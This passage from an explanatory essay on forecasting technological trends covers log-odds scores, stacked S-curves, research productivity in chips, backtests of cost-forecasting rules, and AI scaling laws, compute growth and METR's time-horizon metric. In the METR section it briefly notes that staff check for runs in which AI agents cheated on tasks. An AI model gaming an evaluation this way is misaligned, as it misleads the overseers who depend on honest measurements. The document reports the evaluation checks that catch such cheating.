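| 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 25 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 15 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 27 to 1 | 96.4% | 6.4 | 3.30 |
| 6 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% | 2.4 | 4.39 |
| 7 | 243 to 1 | 99.6% | 0.8 | 5.49 |

Progress measured in percentage points seems to peak around year 2 and is almost over by year 7, even though it is the same every year in log-odds. Constant gains in log-odds mean that the odds, the ratio of growth accomplished to growth remaining, rise exponentially, so the scores follow a logistic curve exactly. An S-curve will therefore fit them perfectly and give a ceiling of 100%, which is the highest possible score on the test rather than a limit on the test-taker's ability.

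Forecasters have used the log-odds scale since at least 1971, when John Fisher and Robert Pry plotted how new products, such as synthetic fibres, took market share from old ones. In their 17 cases, the log-odds of the new product's share rose in nearly straight lines. A market share can't exceed 100%, so its saturation is real, though the market itself may still be growing.

For test scores, the log-odds scale has some theory behind it. In 1960, the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed that the log-odds of answering a question correctly equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. If all questions are equally hard, the log-odds of the whole score rise in step with ability. Real tests mix easy and hard questions, which can produce a bend that log-odds don't remove. Suppose half the questions have a difficulty of −3 and half of +3. When ability rises from −4 to −2, the score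 goes from 13% to 37%, a gain of 1.3 in log-odds. When ability rises by the same amount from −1 to 1, the score only goes from 45% to 55%, a gain of 0.4. The second gain is smaller because the test-taker has already mastered most of the easy questions and can't yet do the hard ones.

Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect near the top of the scale. If the key is wrong for 4% of the questions, a perfect test-taker scores 96%. The test-taker in the table would score 86.4% in year 4, then 92.6%, 94.8% and 95.6% in the next three years. The yearly gain in log-odds would shrink from 0.67 to 0.39 and then 0.17, although ability was rising as fast as before.

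A forecaster who sees a score flatten should first plot it in log-odds, then look for the same test-takers' results on a harder test. If those results are still climbing at the old pace, the easier test caused the bend. Some measures used to chart AI progress can create a bend in this way.

### Long trends made of short ones

A long exponential can consist of several S-curves, each from a different technique that takes over as the previous one reaches its limits. In the air speed record, for example, jet engines took over from propellers.

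Suppose each new technique has a ceiling ten times as high as the one before and reaches its inflection point ten years later. Early on, each technique's contribution doubles about every 14 months. The table shows the techniques' combined contribution in two cases, one where a new technique keeps coming every ten years and one where the final technique reaches its inflection point in year 30.

| Year | New techniques keep coming | No further technique |
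| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 64 | 63 |
| 25 | 155 | 154 |
| 30 | 636 | 611 |
| 35 | 1,550 | 1,064 |
| 40 | 6,362 | 1,109 |

The first column grows tenfold each decade, doubling every three years. The two columns differ by only 4% at year 30, but by a factor of almost six at year 40. The total is therefore nearly useless for telling them apart before they diverge. Breaking the total down by technique is much more informative, because at year 30 the leading technique is already at half its ceiling and further growth depends on whether its successor works.

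In 2005 the marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested the long-standing textbook claim that a technology's performance follows a single S-curve. They traced 14 technologies in four markets: computer memory, monitors, printers and data transfer. A single S-curve did not fit them. Performance typically stayed flat for long stretches and then jumped. Rival technologies also overtook each other more than once or not at all, whereas in the textbook model the new technology passes the old one once and stays ahead.

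*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) extended the work to 25 technologies in six markets, with 804 yearly observations. Its Step And Wait model estimates how large the next jump will be and how long it will take to come, and it predicted performance better than the Bass and Gompertz curves. If technologies usually improve in jumps, a few flat years are weak evidence of a ceiling, as they were for sequencing costs before 2015. Some of the flatness may also come from measuring performance by the best product on the market, which can't improve between launches even if laboratories are making steady progress.

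In 1992, Clayton Christensen, a management researcher at Harvard, studied the disk drive industry using drive specifications from makers around the world and interviews in the industry. Recording density, the amount of data that fits on a square inch of disk, rose from 50,000 bits in 1967 to 1.1 billion in 1995, doubling about every two years. Individual components, however, followed S-curves. For example, drives read and wrote data with heads made of ferrite, a magnetic ceramic, until makers switched to heads made of thin metal films.

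But the curves flattened at different levels for different companies. Some makers got far more out of the old components than others had thought possible, and those that switched early gained no lasting advantage. Christensen concluded that the forecast that a technology is maturing may be a cause of its lack of progress, rather than a result of it. A company that thinks ferrite heads are near their limit moves its engineers to other work, and its ferrite heads stop improving. A forecaster who sees progress in a technology flatten should check whether anyone is still trying to improve it.

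Christensen's results don't really conflict with those of Sood and Tellis, because he found S-curves in single components, while they followed whole technologies, such as magnetic storage, that contain many components.

Disk drives also show that a series of successful techniques doesn't guarantee another. In 2009 Mark Kryder, a former head of research at the disk maker Seagate, and Chang Soo Kim projected that if density kept growing at its recent pace, a small two-disk drive would hold well over 10 terabytes in 2020 and cost about $40. In 2020, drives of that kind held about 2 terabytes. The next technique, which heats the disk with a laser while writing, had existed in the laboratory since the early 2000s, but Seagate didn't ship drives using it in large numbers until around 2024.

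Each earlier replacement was a separate invention, and their regular spacing shows that engineers found each of those in time. Strong demand for storage probably helped by funding a wide search, but it could not make the next invention easy to manufacture. To predict the gap, a forecaster would have had to separate the density data by technique, estimate how much further the current technique could improve, and check whether the next one already worked outside the laboratory.

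### Steady growth from rising effort

Growth can also stay constant because people put more and more work into it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They start from a piece of accounting:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

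For chips, they take the growth rate as a constant 35% a year, continuously compounded, from 1971 to 2014, which equals a doubling every two years. To count researchers, they divide the total research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment makers by the average pay of highly educated workers. This "effective" number of researchers rose 18-fold. Since growth had not sped up, research productivity must have fallen 18-fold, or by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years.

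Suppose the industry had frozen its research effort in 2014. If productivity kept falling by 6.8% a year regardless, the doubling time would lengthen from two years to about four after a decade and eight after two. It may be more realistic to assume that productivity falls only as chips get denser and the easy improvements run out. On the figures above, each 1% rise in density then lowers productivity by about 0.2%, and the growth rate t years after the freeze is

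35% / (1 + 0.068t)

The doubling time would then be 3.4 years after a decade and 4.7 after two. Either way, growth starts to slow as soon as the effort stops growing. Forecasters can't see this coming from a chart of chip density up to that day.

The factor of 18 is quite uncertain. In the working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) show that it depends on whose research they count. When they weight each company's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, the factor is 8. A broader count gives 26, and counting only Intel gives 347, but Intel was a start-up in 1971, with 0.4% of the industry's research spending. A draft from January 2017 had put the main estimate at more than 75, four times the figure published that September. Research effort rose in every version, and even a factor of 8 means that it doubled about every 14 years.

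A more basic objection concerns how Bloom and colleagues count ideas. They define one idea as whatever raises performance by a constant percentage, so doubling density from 1 to 2 counts as the same number of ideas as doubling it from 1,000 to 2,000. They admit that this definition is convenient and that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" According to NYU Stern's *How Should We Assess Economic Growth?*, the economist Thomas Philippon thinks new ideas add to knowledge rather than multiply it. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that productivity in the US economy as a whole has grown by roughly constant amounts, not constant percentages.

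Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplied chip density by about 3 million. If an idea is defined as a fixed number of extra transistors per square millimetre, the yearly output of ideas also rose about 3-million-fold. There were 18 times as many researchers, so by this measure each one became about 165,000 times more productive. This additive definition seems odd for chips, because their density grew exponentially, but it shows that the finding of falling research productivity depends partly on the choice of units.

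Others count ideas directly. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of US companies over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of research input had risen, while companies' growth, adjusted for patenting, had fallen. According to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, which discusses an earlier version of the study, the average company's ratio of patents to research spending has risen 50% since 1977. The number of breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, has tripled per research dollar. The magazine suggests that getting good inventions to market has become harder. If farmers don't buy a better seed, for instance, average crop yields stay flat even though the research succeeded.

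Patents are also an unreliable unit. Bronwyn Hall and Rosemarie Ziedonis found in 2001 that American semiconductor companies had roughly doubled their patents per research dollar in the decade after 1982, largely because they wanted patents to bargain with in disputes. The seed example also fits chips poorly, because customers bought denser chips as fast as factories could make them.

Research spending matters more to a forecaster than the argument over ideas. However ideas are defined, each doubling of chip density took more research than the one before, and no industry's research budget can grow faster than its sales forever. A forecaster can plot research spending alongside chip density and ask how much longer the spending can grow.

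### Which trends become famous

People know Moore's law because it lasted. If 1,000 technologies each need a new technique every decade and have a 50% chance of finding one, about 31 will have succeeded every time after five decades, and these will be the ones with names and textbook charts. Each still has a 50% chance of finding the next technique, but someone who sees five successes out of five might think a sixth is very likely. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for such cases, puts the chance at 6/7, or 86%.

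The real chance surely differs between technologies, and a long record is evidence that a technology is one of the better ones. But the record of a famous trend overstates how long trends last in general. Sood and colleagues found that neither Moore's law nor Kryder's law, its counterpart for magnetic disks, held for every technology even within a single market. They also point out that Moore's law became a target that chipmakers worked to meet, so its fame may have helped it last.

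A loosely worded law is also harder to disprove, because if people can choose the quantity and the slope afterwards, some version will nearly always seem to hold. In some versions of Moore's law, performance doubles every year, and in others it doubles every 18 months. Over ten years, that is the difference between a thousandfold and a hundredfold improvement. Moore remarked in 1995 that the name had come to cover almost anything in the semiconductor industry that looks straight on a logarithmic chart.

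To avoid this, a forecaster has to list technologies, for example from an old trade directory, before looking at how they turned out, and keep the failures in. The share of those technologies whose trends lasted another ten years is a much better starting point than the history of chips.

### Late data and new instruments

The last points on a chart determine whether a trend seems to be bending, but they are usually the least reliable. Suppose a quantity grows by 40% a year, from 100 to 140 to 196, but only 70% of the reports for the latest year have come in. The chart then ends at 137, showing a 2% fall instead of 40% growth.

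Patent counts have this problem. In 2001 Hall, Adam Jaffe and Manuel Trajtenberg warned that when researchers date granted patents by the year of application, the count drops in the last few years because the patent office is still examining many of the applications. A forecaster can catch the error by comparing figures of the same age. In the example, the first count for the previous year would have been 70% of 140, or 98, and the rise from 98 to 137 is the full 40%. This works as long as reports arrive no more slowly than they used to. It doesn't help when statisticians change their method, as may happen with national counts of solar panels.

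A change of instrument can bend a curve as well, as the new sequencing machines of 2008 did to the cost per base.

In a well-studied case from climate research, automatic buoys gradually replaced ships as the main source of sea temperature measurements, and buoys read about 0.12 °C cooler. If the buoys' share of the readings rises by 50 percentage points in a decade, the switch alone lowers the average by 0.06 °C, enough to hide more than half of a 0.1 °C warming. In 2015 Thomas Karl and colleagues at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration corrected for this and several other changes, and most of the apparent slowdown in global warming after 1998 disappeared.

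Karl and colleagues could estimate the difference because ships and buoys had measured the same waters at the same time. This kind of overlap is the best check on any new instrument. Critics still suspected that the correction had created the warming, so in 2017 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues built separate records from buoys alone, from satellites and from drifting floats. Each record used one type of instrument throughout, and they agreed closely with the corrected series.

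## How accurate are simple forecasting rules when the stage is unknown?

Famous misses can't show how often forecasters are wrong, because people collect them for being wrong. In Astral Codex Ten's ranking of forecasts that announced a levelling-off too early, a forecast about AI comes first, the solar outlooks second, and United Nations birth-rate projections third. The UN projections repeatedly showed falling birth rates flattening out while the real rates kept dropping. Someone with the opposite view could cite supersonic airliners and the two billion genomes as examples of the opposite error. Neither list would show which error is more common, even though both would be accurate. To find that out, researchers have to choose the technologies and the forecasting rule first and then count every forecast.

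### Six rules and 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues backtested six forecasting rules on the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each.

Wright's law produced the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Wright's law is the learning curve already described for solar panels, in which cost depends on cumulative production. In the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage every year. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that the researchers left it out of the final comparison.

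Wright's law and Moore's law performed alike because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every series. If cumulative production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts cost by 20%, cost falls about 7% a year, and both laws give the same forecast. They diverge when production growth changes pace. If doubling slowed to every six years, Wright's law would give a fall of less than 4% a year, while Moore's law would still give 7%. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found Wright's law only slightly more accurate. It also found that the two laws usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts, so their agreement should give a forecaster little extra confidence.

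Errors grew the further ahead the forecasts looked. For example, using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two either way. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with an expected error of more than a factor of five.

### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a simpler rule and worked out in advance how large its errors should be. They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

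y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + noise

Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by an average amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so a forecast starts from the latest cost rather than from a line fitted to all the past data. The forecast of the logarithm τ years ahead is its latest value plus τ times its average yearly change over the last m years.

The forecast can miss for two reasons. New shocks accumulate, and the estimated drift is slightly wrong, which matters more every year. If K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, the expected squared error is

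K² × (τ + τ²/m)

With five years of data, this gives a typical error of about 1.1K after one year, 5.5K after ten and 10K after twenty. With 16 years of data, the error after twenty years falls to 6.7K.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This seems to be because shocks are correlated, so one unusually good year tends to follow another. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the formula matched the errors well. Forecasts that used more past data were also more accurate, which is a reason not to extend only the last few years of a trend.

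The table shows the results of applying their corrected formula to four of the technologies, using all the data they had for each. About two-thirds of outcomes should fall within the typical error.

| Technology | Average fall in cost per year | Forecast cost after ten years | Typical error after ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Milk (US) | 2% | 82% of today's | Factor of 1.1 |
| Solar panels | 10% | 37% | Factor of 2 |
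| Transistors | 39% | 0.7% | Factor of 3 |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.02% | Factor of about 110 |

Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. Genome sequencing is the extreme case, because its short record included the collapse in costs after 2007. A forecast from the 2013 data would have put the cost of a genome at about $4 in May 2022, when it was actually $525. That estimate was more than a hundred times too low and useless as a single number, but a large miss was foreseeable because the typical error for a forecast that far ahead was a factor of about 70.

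A weakness of the test is that Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies whose costs had clearly fallen, and they judged this using the complete series, including years that a forecaster at the time could not have seen. This left out some technologies that had stalled, and also nuclear power, whose costs rose. About three quarters of the remaining 53 are chemicals. The results therefore show how well the rule works for technologies whose costs keep falling. The costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation, according to Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*.

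### Forecasts of energy costs

Way and colleagues applied a version of Wright's law with error ranges to solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water. In backtests on the first three, most later costs fell within the 95% ranges. But the backtests used the amounts that manufacturers actually went on to produce. A real forecaster would have had to predict those amounts too, which the energy agencies failed to do for solar power.

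Even so, the contrast with the models that inform climate policy is large. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of building solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year, or 80% over the decade, compared with 23% under the average projection.

Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, report that outcomes have typically fallen within the 95% ranges of forecasts of this kind. That is a lenient test, because the ranges are wide. Solar panels allow a sharper check. Farmer and Lafond's rule, starting from $0.82 a watt in 2013, gives $0.30 for 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the actual cost at $0.26 in 2020 dollars, or about $0.23 in 2013 dollars, so the forecast was roughly 30% too high.

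Solar and wind costs rose in 2025, according to BloombergNEF figures reported in SmartestEnergy's *Battery storage costs drop to new low*. One year's rise is weak evidence about the trend. If panel costs fall 10% a year on average and yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 15%, costs will rise in about one year in four even while the trend holds.

Simple rules have underestimated progress in energy technology more often than they have overestimated it. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that in the comparison by Meng and colleagues mentioned earlier, the cost forecasts for 2019 were too high for five of the six technologies. In Farmer and Lafond's wider collection, forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no detectable bias. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

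### How much should a forecast flatten?

The best evidence for flattening comes from forecasting competitions, in which the organisers score many methods' forecasts of the same series against data they have held back. Spyros Makridakis and colleagues have run several since 1982. Their fourth, in 2018, used 100,000 series, mostly from business, finance, economics and population statistics.

A damped trend multiplies each further step by a number φ slightly below 1:

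forecast = latest level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × latest trend

In the 2018 M4 forecasting competition, the standard method that extends the trend in full had an average error of 13.8%. A method that ignored trends had an error of 13.1%, and the damped trend method, which gradually flattens the trend, had an error of 12.7%. Some flattening is therefore the right default for an ordinary economic series.

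Technology trends can be stronger and last longer than the trends in those series. The competition asked for forecasts at most six years ahead for yearly data, and many of its series had weak trends that a few noisy observations could create or reverse. The yearly fall in transistor costs, by contrast, was about twice as large as the yearly noise, and it lasted for decades. Damping also limits total future growth, to nine times the latest year's growth when φ is 0.9. Applied to the logarithm of a quantity that doubles every two years, this limit allows only four and a half more doublings. A forecaster who damped chip growth this way in 1975 would have ruled out most of the eleven doublings that occurred by 1995.

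S-curves are another way to build flattening into a forecast. Early data can't determine a ceiling, but past technologies can show which ceilings and shapes are common. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, collected 120 technologies that had nearly finished growing, from canals to mobile phones, and found that their curves had much the same shape. The damping power p discussed earlier fits them best at about 2/3, which puts the inflection point at 46% of the ceiling, between those of the Gompertz and logistic curves.

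Wagenvoort combined this shape with typical growth rates and backtested the result. Forecasts made when a technology had reached 5% of its final level were typically within a factor of two, sometimes decades ahead. The logistic did somewhat worse, and the Gompertz curve's forecasts were strongly biased low. The forecast ranges were still too narrow, so Wagenvoort widened them to match the backtest errors.

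This is encouraging, but all 120 technologies succeeded, and only 68 had enough early data for a forecast at 5% of their final level. A forecaster also doesn't know when a technology has reached that point. In Wagenvoort's own forecast, solar power could now be anywhere from 0.3% to 14% of the way to its ceiling, and the 90% range for its output in 2050 runs from 13,000 to 470,000 terawatt-hours.

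### A hundred predictions for the year 2000

Those tests score forecasts of quantities that people were already measuring. Predictions of new inventions are harder to score, and the best-known attempt is the review of Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list mentioned earlier. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate each of the hundred innovations. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, explains that the experts used a five-point scale, with "Bingo" at the top and "What?" at the bottom. A prediction counted as correct if its average rating fell in the top two grades.

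About 45% of the predictions passed. Albright sorted them into nine fields, including transport, health, materials, defence and aerospace. Only computers and communication scored above 50%, at about 80%. The judges gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, computers in business, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. They gave their worst to human hibernation, missile defence, and nuclear explosives for mining and excavation.

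Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind the list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected about that share of the list to come true, which would make them badly overconfident. But some items were so vague that the judges disagreed about what counted, and nobody had asked other experts in 1967 for their own odds. Without that comparison, it is hard to say whether 45% is a poor result.

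The economist John Kay argues in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) that anyone who extended the trends of 1966 would have expected too much progress in transport, materials and medicine, and too little only in electronics. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) found that predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change, and that fewer than half of all the predictions had come true or were on their way to doing so.

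### How long does an unexplained trend last?

Sometimes a forecaster knows only how long a trend has lasted. Lindy's law holds that the trend will last about as long again. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a derivation in 1993. He had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned that nothing was special about the moment of his visit. So there was a 50% chance that he was in the middle half of the Wall's life and that it would stand for another 2⅔ to 24 years. It fell 20 years later, within that range.

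Suppose a trend has lasted T years and that today is equally likely to be any moment of its whole life. It lasts more than x further years only if its total life exceeds T + x, which means that today falls within the first T/(T + x) of that life. The chance of this is T/(T + x), so

chance that the trend ends within x years = x / (T + x)

The chance is 50% when x equals T, so the median remaining life equals the age so far. The average remaining life is infinite under this formula.

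Astral Codex Ten applies the rule to AI, where the answer depends almost entirely on the starting date. If the trend began in 2019, roughly when developers began improving models by making them much larger, it is seven years old, and the chance that it ends within two more years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%. If the pace changed two and a half years ago, counting from then gives 2/(2.5 + 2), or 44%. Counting from 2012, when neural networks won a major image-recognition contest, gives about 12%.

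The right start date depends on what the forecast claims. If it claims that AI will keep improving quickly, 2019 is reasonable, because a change from one fast pace to another doesn't interrupt fast improvement. A forecast that the present doubling time will continue has to count from when that doubling time began. The forecaster then needs evidence that the pace really changed, such as a new training method introduced at that time, because a search for the most striking break in the data will find one even if there is only noise. A forecaster who thinks there is an even chance that the break is real can average the two results, which gives 33%.

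Even with the right start date, the formula only estimates when the trend will end in some way, which could include speeding up. It also fails when other information is available. The physicist Carlton Caves made this point in 2000 with a list of 24 dogs. He offered to bet Gott that each of the six oldest, all over ten, would die before doubling its age, and Gott declined. People know roughly how long dogs live, and that knowledge should override the formula, as should knowledge of how a technology works. The formula also assumes that people observe a trend at a random moment, but they tend to ask how long a trend will last when it has become famous or seems to be in trouble.

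### A procedure for forecasting

These results suggest a procedure that a forecaster can follow without knowing the stage of a trend.

1. Backtest several curves. They should include a straight line on a logarithmic scale, a damped version of it and at least one S-curve. The forecaster should score all of them on the same scale and repeat the test from several past dates. It helps to test them on similar technologies too, including some that stalled. Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues (2024), in *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, examine S-curve models of energy technologies and call for scientifically justified ways to assess how reliable such models are.

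2. Average the forecasts, giving more weight to curves that did better. In the 2018 competition, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations. Suppose a quantity has doubled every two years for 12 years. Over the next ten, the straight line gives 32-fold growth, and a damped line with φ at 0.9 gives about 8-fold. If the straight line has earned three quarters of the weight, averaging the logarithms gives about 22-fold. The curves should differ in how they treat a slowdown, since averaging Moore's law with Wright's law removes little error.

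3. Give a range that widens with time. If the yearly shocks in this example have a standard deviation of 20%, Farmer and Lafond's corrected formula gives a typical error of a factor of 2 after five years and about 3 after ten. Around the straight line alone, the ten-year range is therefore roughly 10-fold to 100-fold. Disagreement between the curves is a reason to widen it further.

4. Name a mechanism before naming a ceiling. Way and colleagues found that energy modellers had repeatedly assumed a minimum cost for solar power, without evidence for one, and that actual costs had then fallen below it. Baumgärtner and Farmer do forecast a minimum for wind power, of about $35 per megawatt-hour, but they derive it from the parts of the cost. Turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year, while the cost of installing them and everything else around them has not fallen in almost three decades, probably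 because bigger turbines are harder to put up. As turbines get cheaper, that unchanging part makes up more and more of the total. The forecast could still be wrong, but anyone can check it by watching whether installation costs start to fall.

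## What do the curves of AI progress measure, and what keeps them rising?

AI progress, like the cost of wind power, is easier to forecast once its sources are separated. Scaling laws relate a model's error to its size, or to the amount of data or computation used to train it. Trends over time track how the best models improve from year to year, which depends on scaling laws as well as growth in spending, faster chips and better methods. The trend can slow even while a scaling law holds, if developers can no longer afford to keep multiplying model size, data and computation.

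### Scaling laws

Developers train a language model by having it predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. The model's error, called the loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted a law to their losses. If a developer strikes the best balance between model size and data, the law reduces to

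L = E + aC^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and a and b are constants. E is the loss that no amount of training removes, because text is partly unpredictable. Hoffmann and colleagues put E at 1.69, and their results imply a b of about 0.154. Halving the part of the loss above E therefore takes about 90 times as much computation (2^(1/0.154)), and each further halving multiplies the computation by about 90 again. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the data in 2024, and their results imply a factor of about 50.

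The law doesn't include time, so a forecaster has to add the growth of the inputs to turn it into a trend. If computation quadruples every year, the part of the loss above E falls by 19% a year. If better methods also cut the computation needed for a given loss by a factor of 2.8 a year, it falls by 31% a year. If developers then stopped increasing computation but methods kept improving at the same rate, the decline would immediately slow to 15% a year, about half as fast, even though the law still held.

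Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability, because it doesn't show which tasks a model can do. Developers now train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which they reward a model for succeeding at tasks, and the law for predicting text doesn't cover that stage of training.

### Growth in the inputs and its limits

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the total AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Training runs can't grow faster than total capacity forever. If the largest run used 5% of the world's capacity, and runs kept quadrupling each year while capacity grew 2.5-fold, one run would need all of it after a little over six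 years.

The same chips also run finished models. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity for running AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Growth in raw capacity therefore understates how much more work the new chips can do.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $150 billion on buildings and equipment in 2023 and about $410 billion in 2025. Early in 2026 they planned to spend about $650 billion that year. That is growth of roughly 60% a year, though some of the money goes to warehouses and ordinary cloud services.

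Progress in methods is harder to measure. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a fixed loss had halved about every eight months since 2012, which is the factor of 2.8 a year used above. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of this gain to the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over the design it replaced grows with the amount of computation, so part of the measured gain depends on growth in computation and would slow if that growth slowed.

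In another issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices fell for any other transformative technology in history. Cheaper chips and competition also affect prices, so this decline doesn't measure better methods alone.

In 2024 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be in 2030, given the likely supply of each input. The first three rows of the table compare their estimates with the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The other two rows come from other Epoch AI work.

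| Input | Cited limit | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electric power | A run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's | 2030 |
| Chips | 50,000 times as large | 2030 |
| Data, including images and video | 80,000 times as large | 2030 |
| Public text written by people | Developers will have used all of it | 2026–2032 |
| Length of a training run | Longer runs stop being worthwhile | About 2027 |

If the computation used in training runs quadruples every year, it will reach 10,000 times GPT-4's in late 2029, so power would be the first of the three supply limits to matter. The estimated range for the power limit was 1,000 to 100,000 times GPT-4's computation, but at fourfold annual growth, that hundredfold difference moves the date by only 3.3 years. Most of these limits depend on how fast companies build power stations and chip factories, so enough investment could raise them, as better lenses raised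 the limits of lithography.

If the four companies' investment kept growing by 60% a year, it would pass $4 trillion in 2030, or about 3% of world output. Unless revenue from AI grows about as fast, investment will have to slow by around then. Moore applied a similar economic limit to chip sales, and it proved reliable.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., March 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which expresses an AI system's ability in human working time. To measure each task's length, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete it as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts.

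Next, an AI agent attempts every task, usually six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A program scores the results, and staff check for runs in which the agent cheated. METR then fits a logistic curve for each model:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β shows how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. For example, if α is 4.8 and β is 0.6, the horizon is 2^8 = 256 minutes, a little over four hours. The same model would have an 80% chance on tasks of about 52 minutes.

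Finally, METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. The earlier steps don't use the release dates, so they don't force the growth to be exponential. METR doesn't fit an S-curve, because early data can't determine its ceiling.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, based on how long they take people. Agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

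The 80% horizon adds less information than it seems to. METR (2026) explains that the curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit both ends separately. If a model gets better at very hard tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, which can lower the model's 80% horizon.

### When the tasks ran out

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table shows the doubling times in days.

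| Models released since | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models. For models since 2023, it fell by a fifth, mostly because the tasks had changed. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. But doubling times are shorter for later starting dates on both the old and new tasks, so the change of tasks can't explain the whole speed-up.

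The larger suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. The best models soon solved so much of the suite that they failed too few tasks to show where their success rate fell to 50%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in early March METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Small choices in the analysis also began to matter more. Shortly before that estimate, METR (2026) had corrected a modelling mistake, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but affected earlier ones less. By May only five tasks took 16 hours or more, and METR warned that measurements above that length were unreliable.

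Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows tenfold a year.

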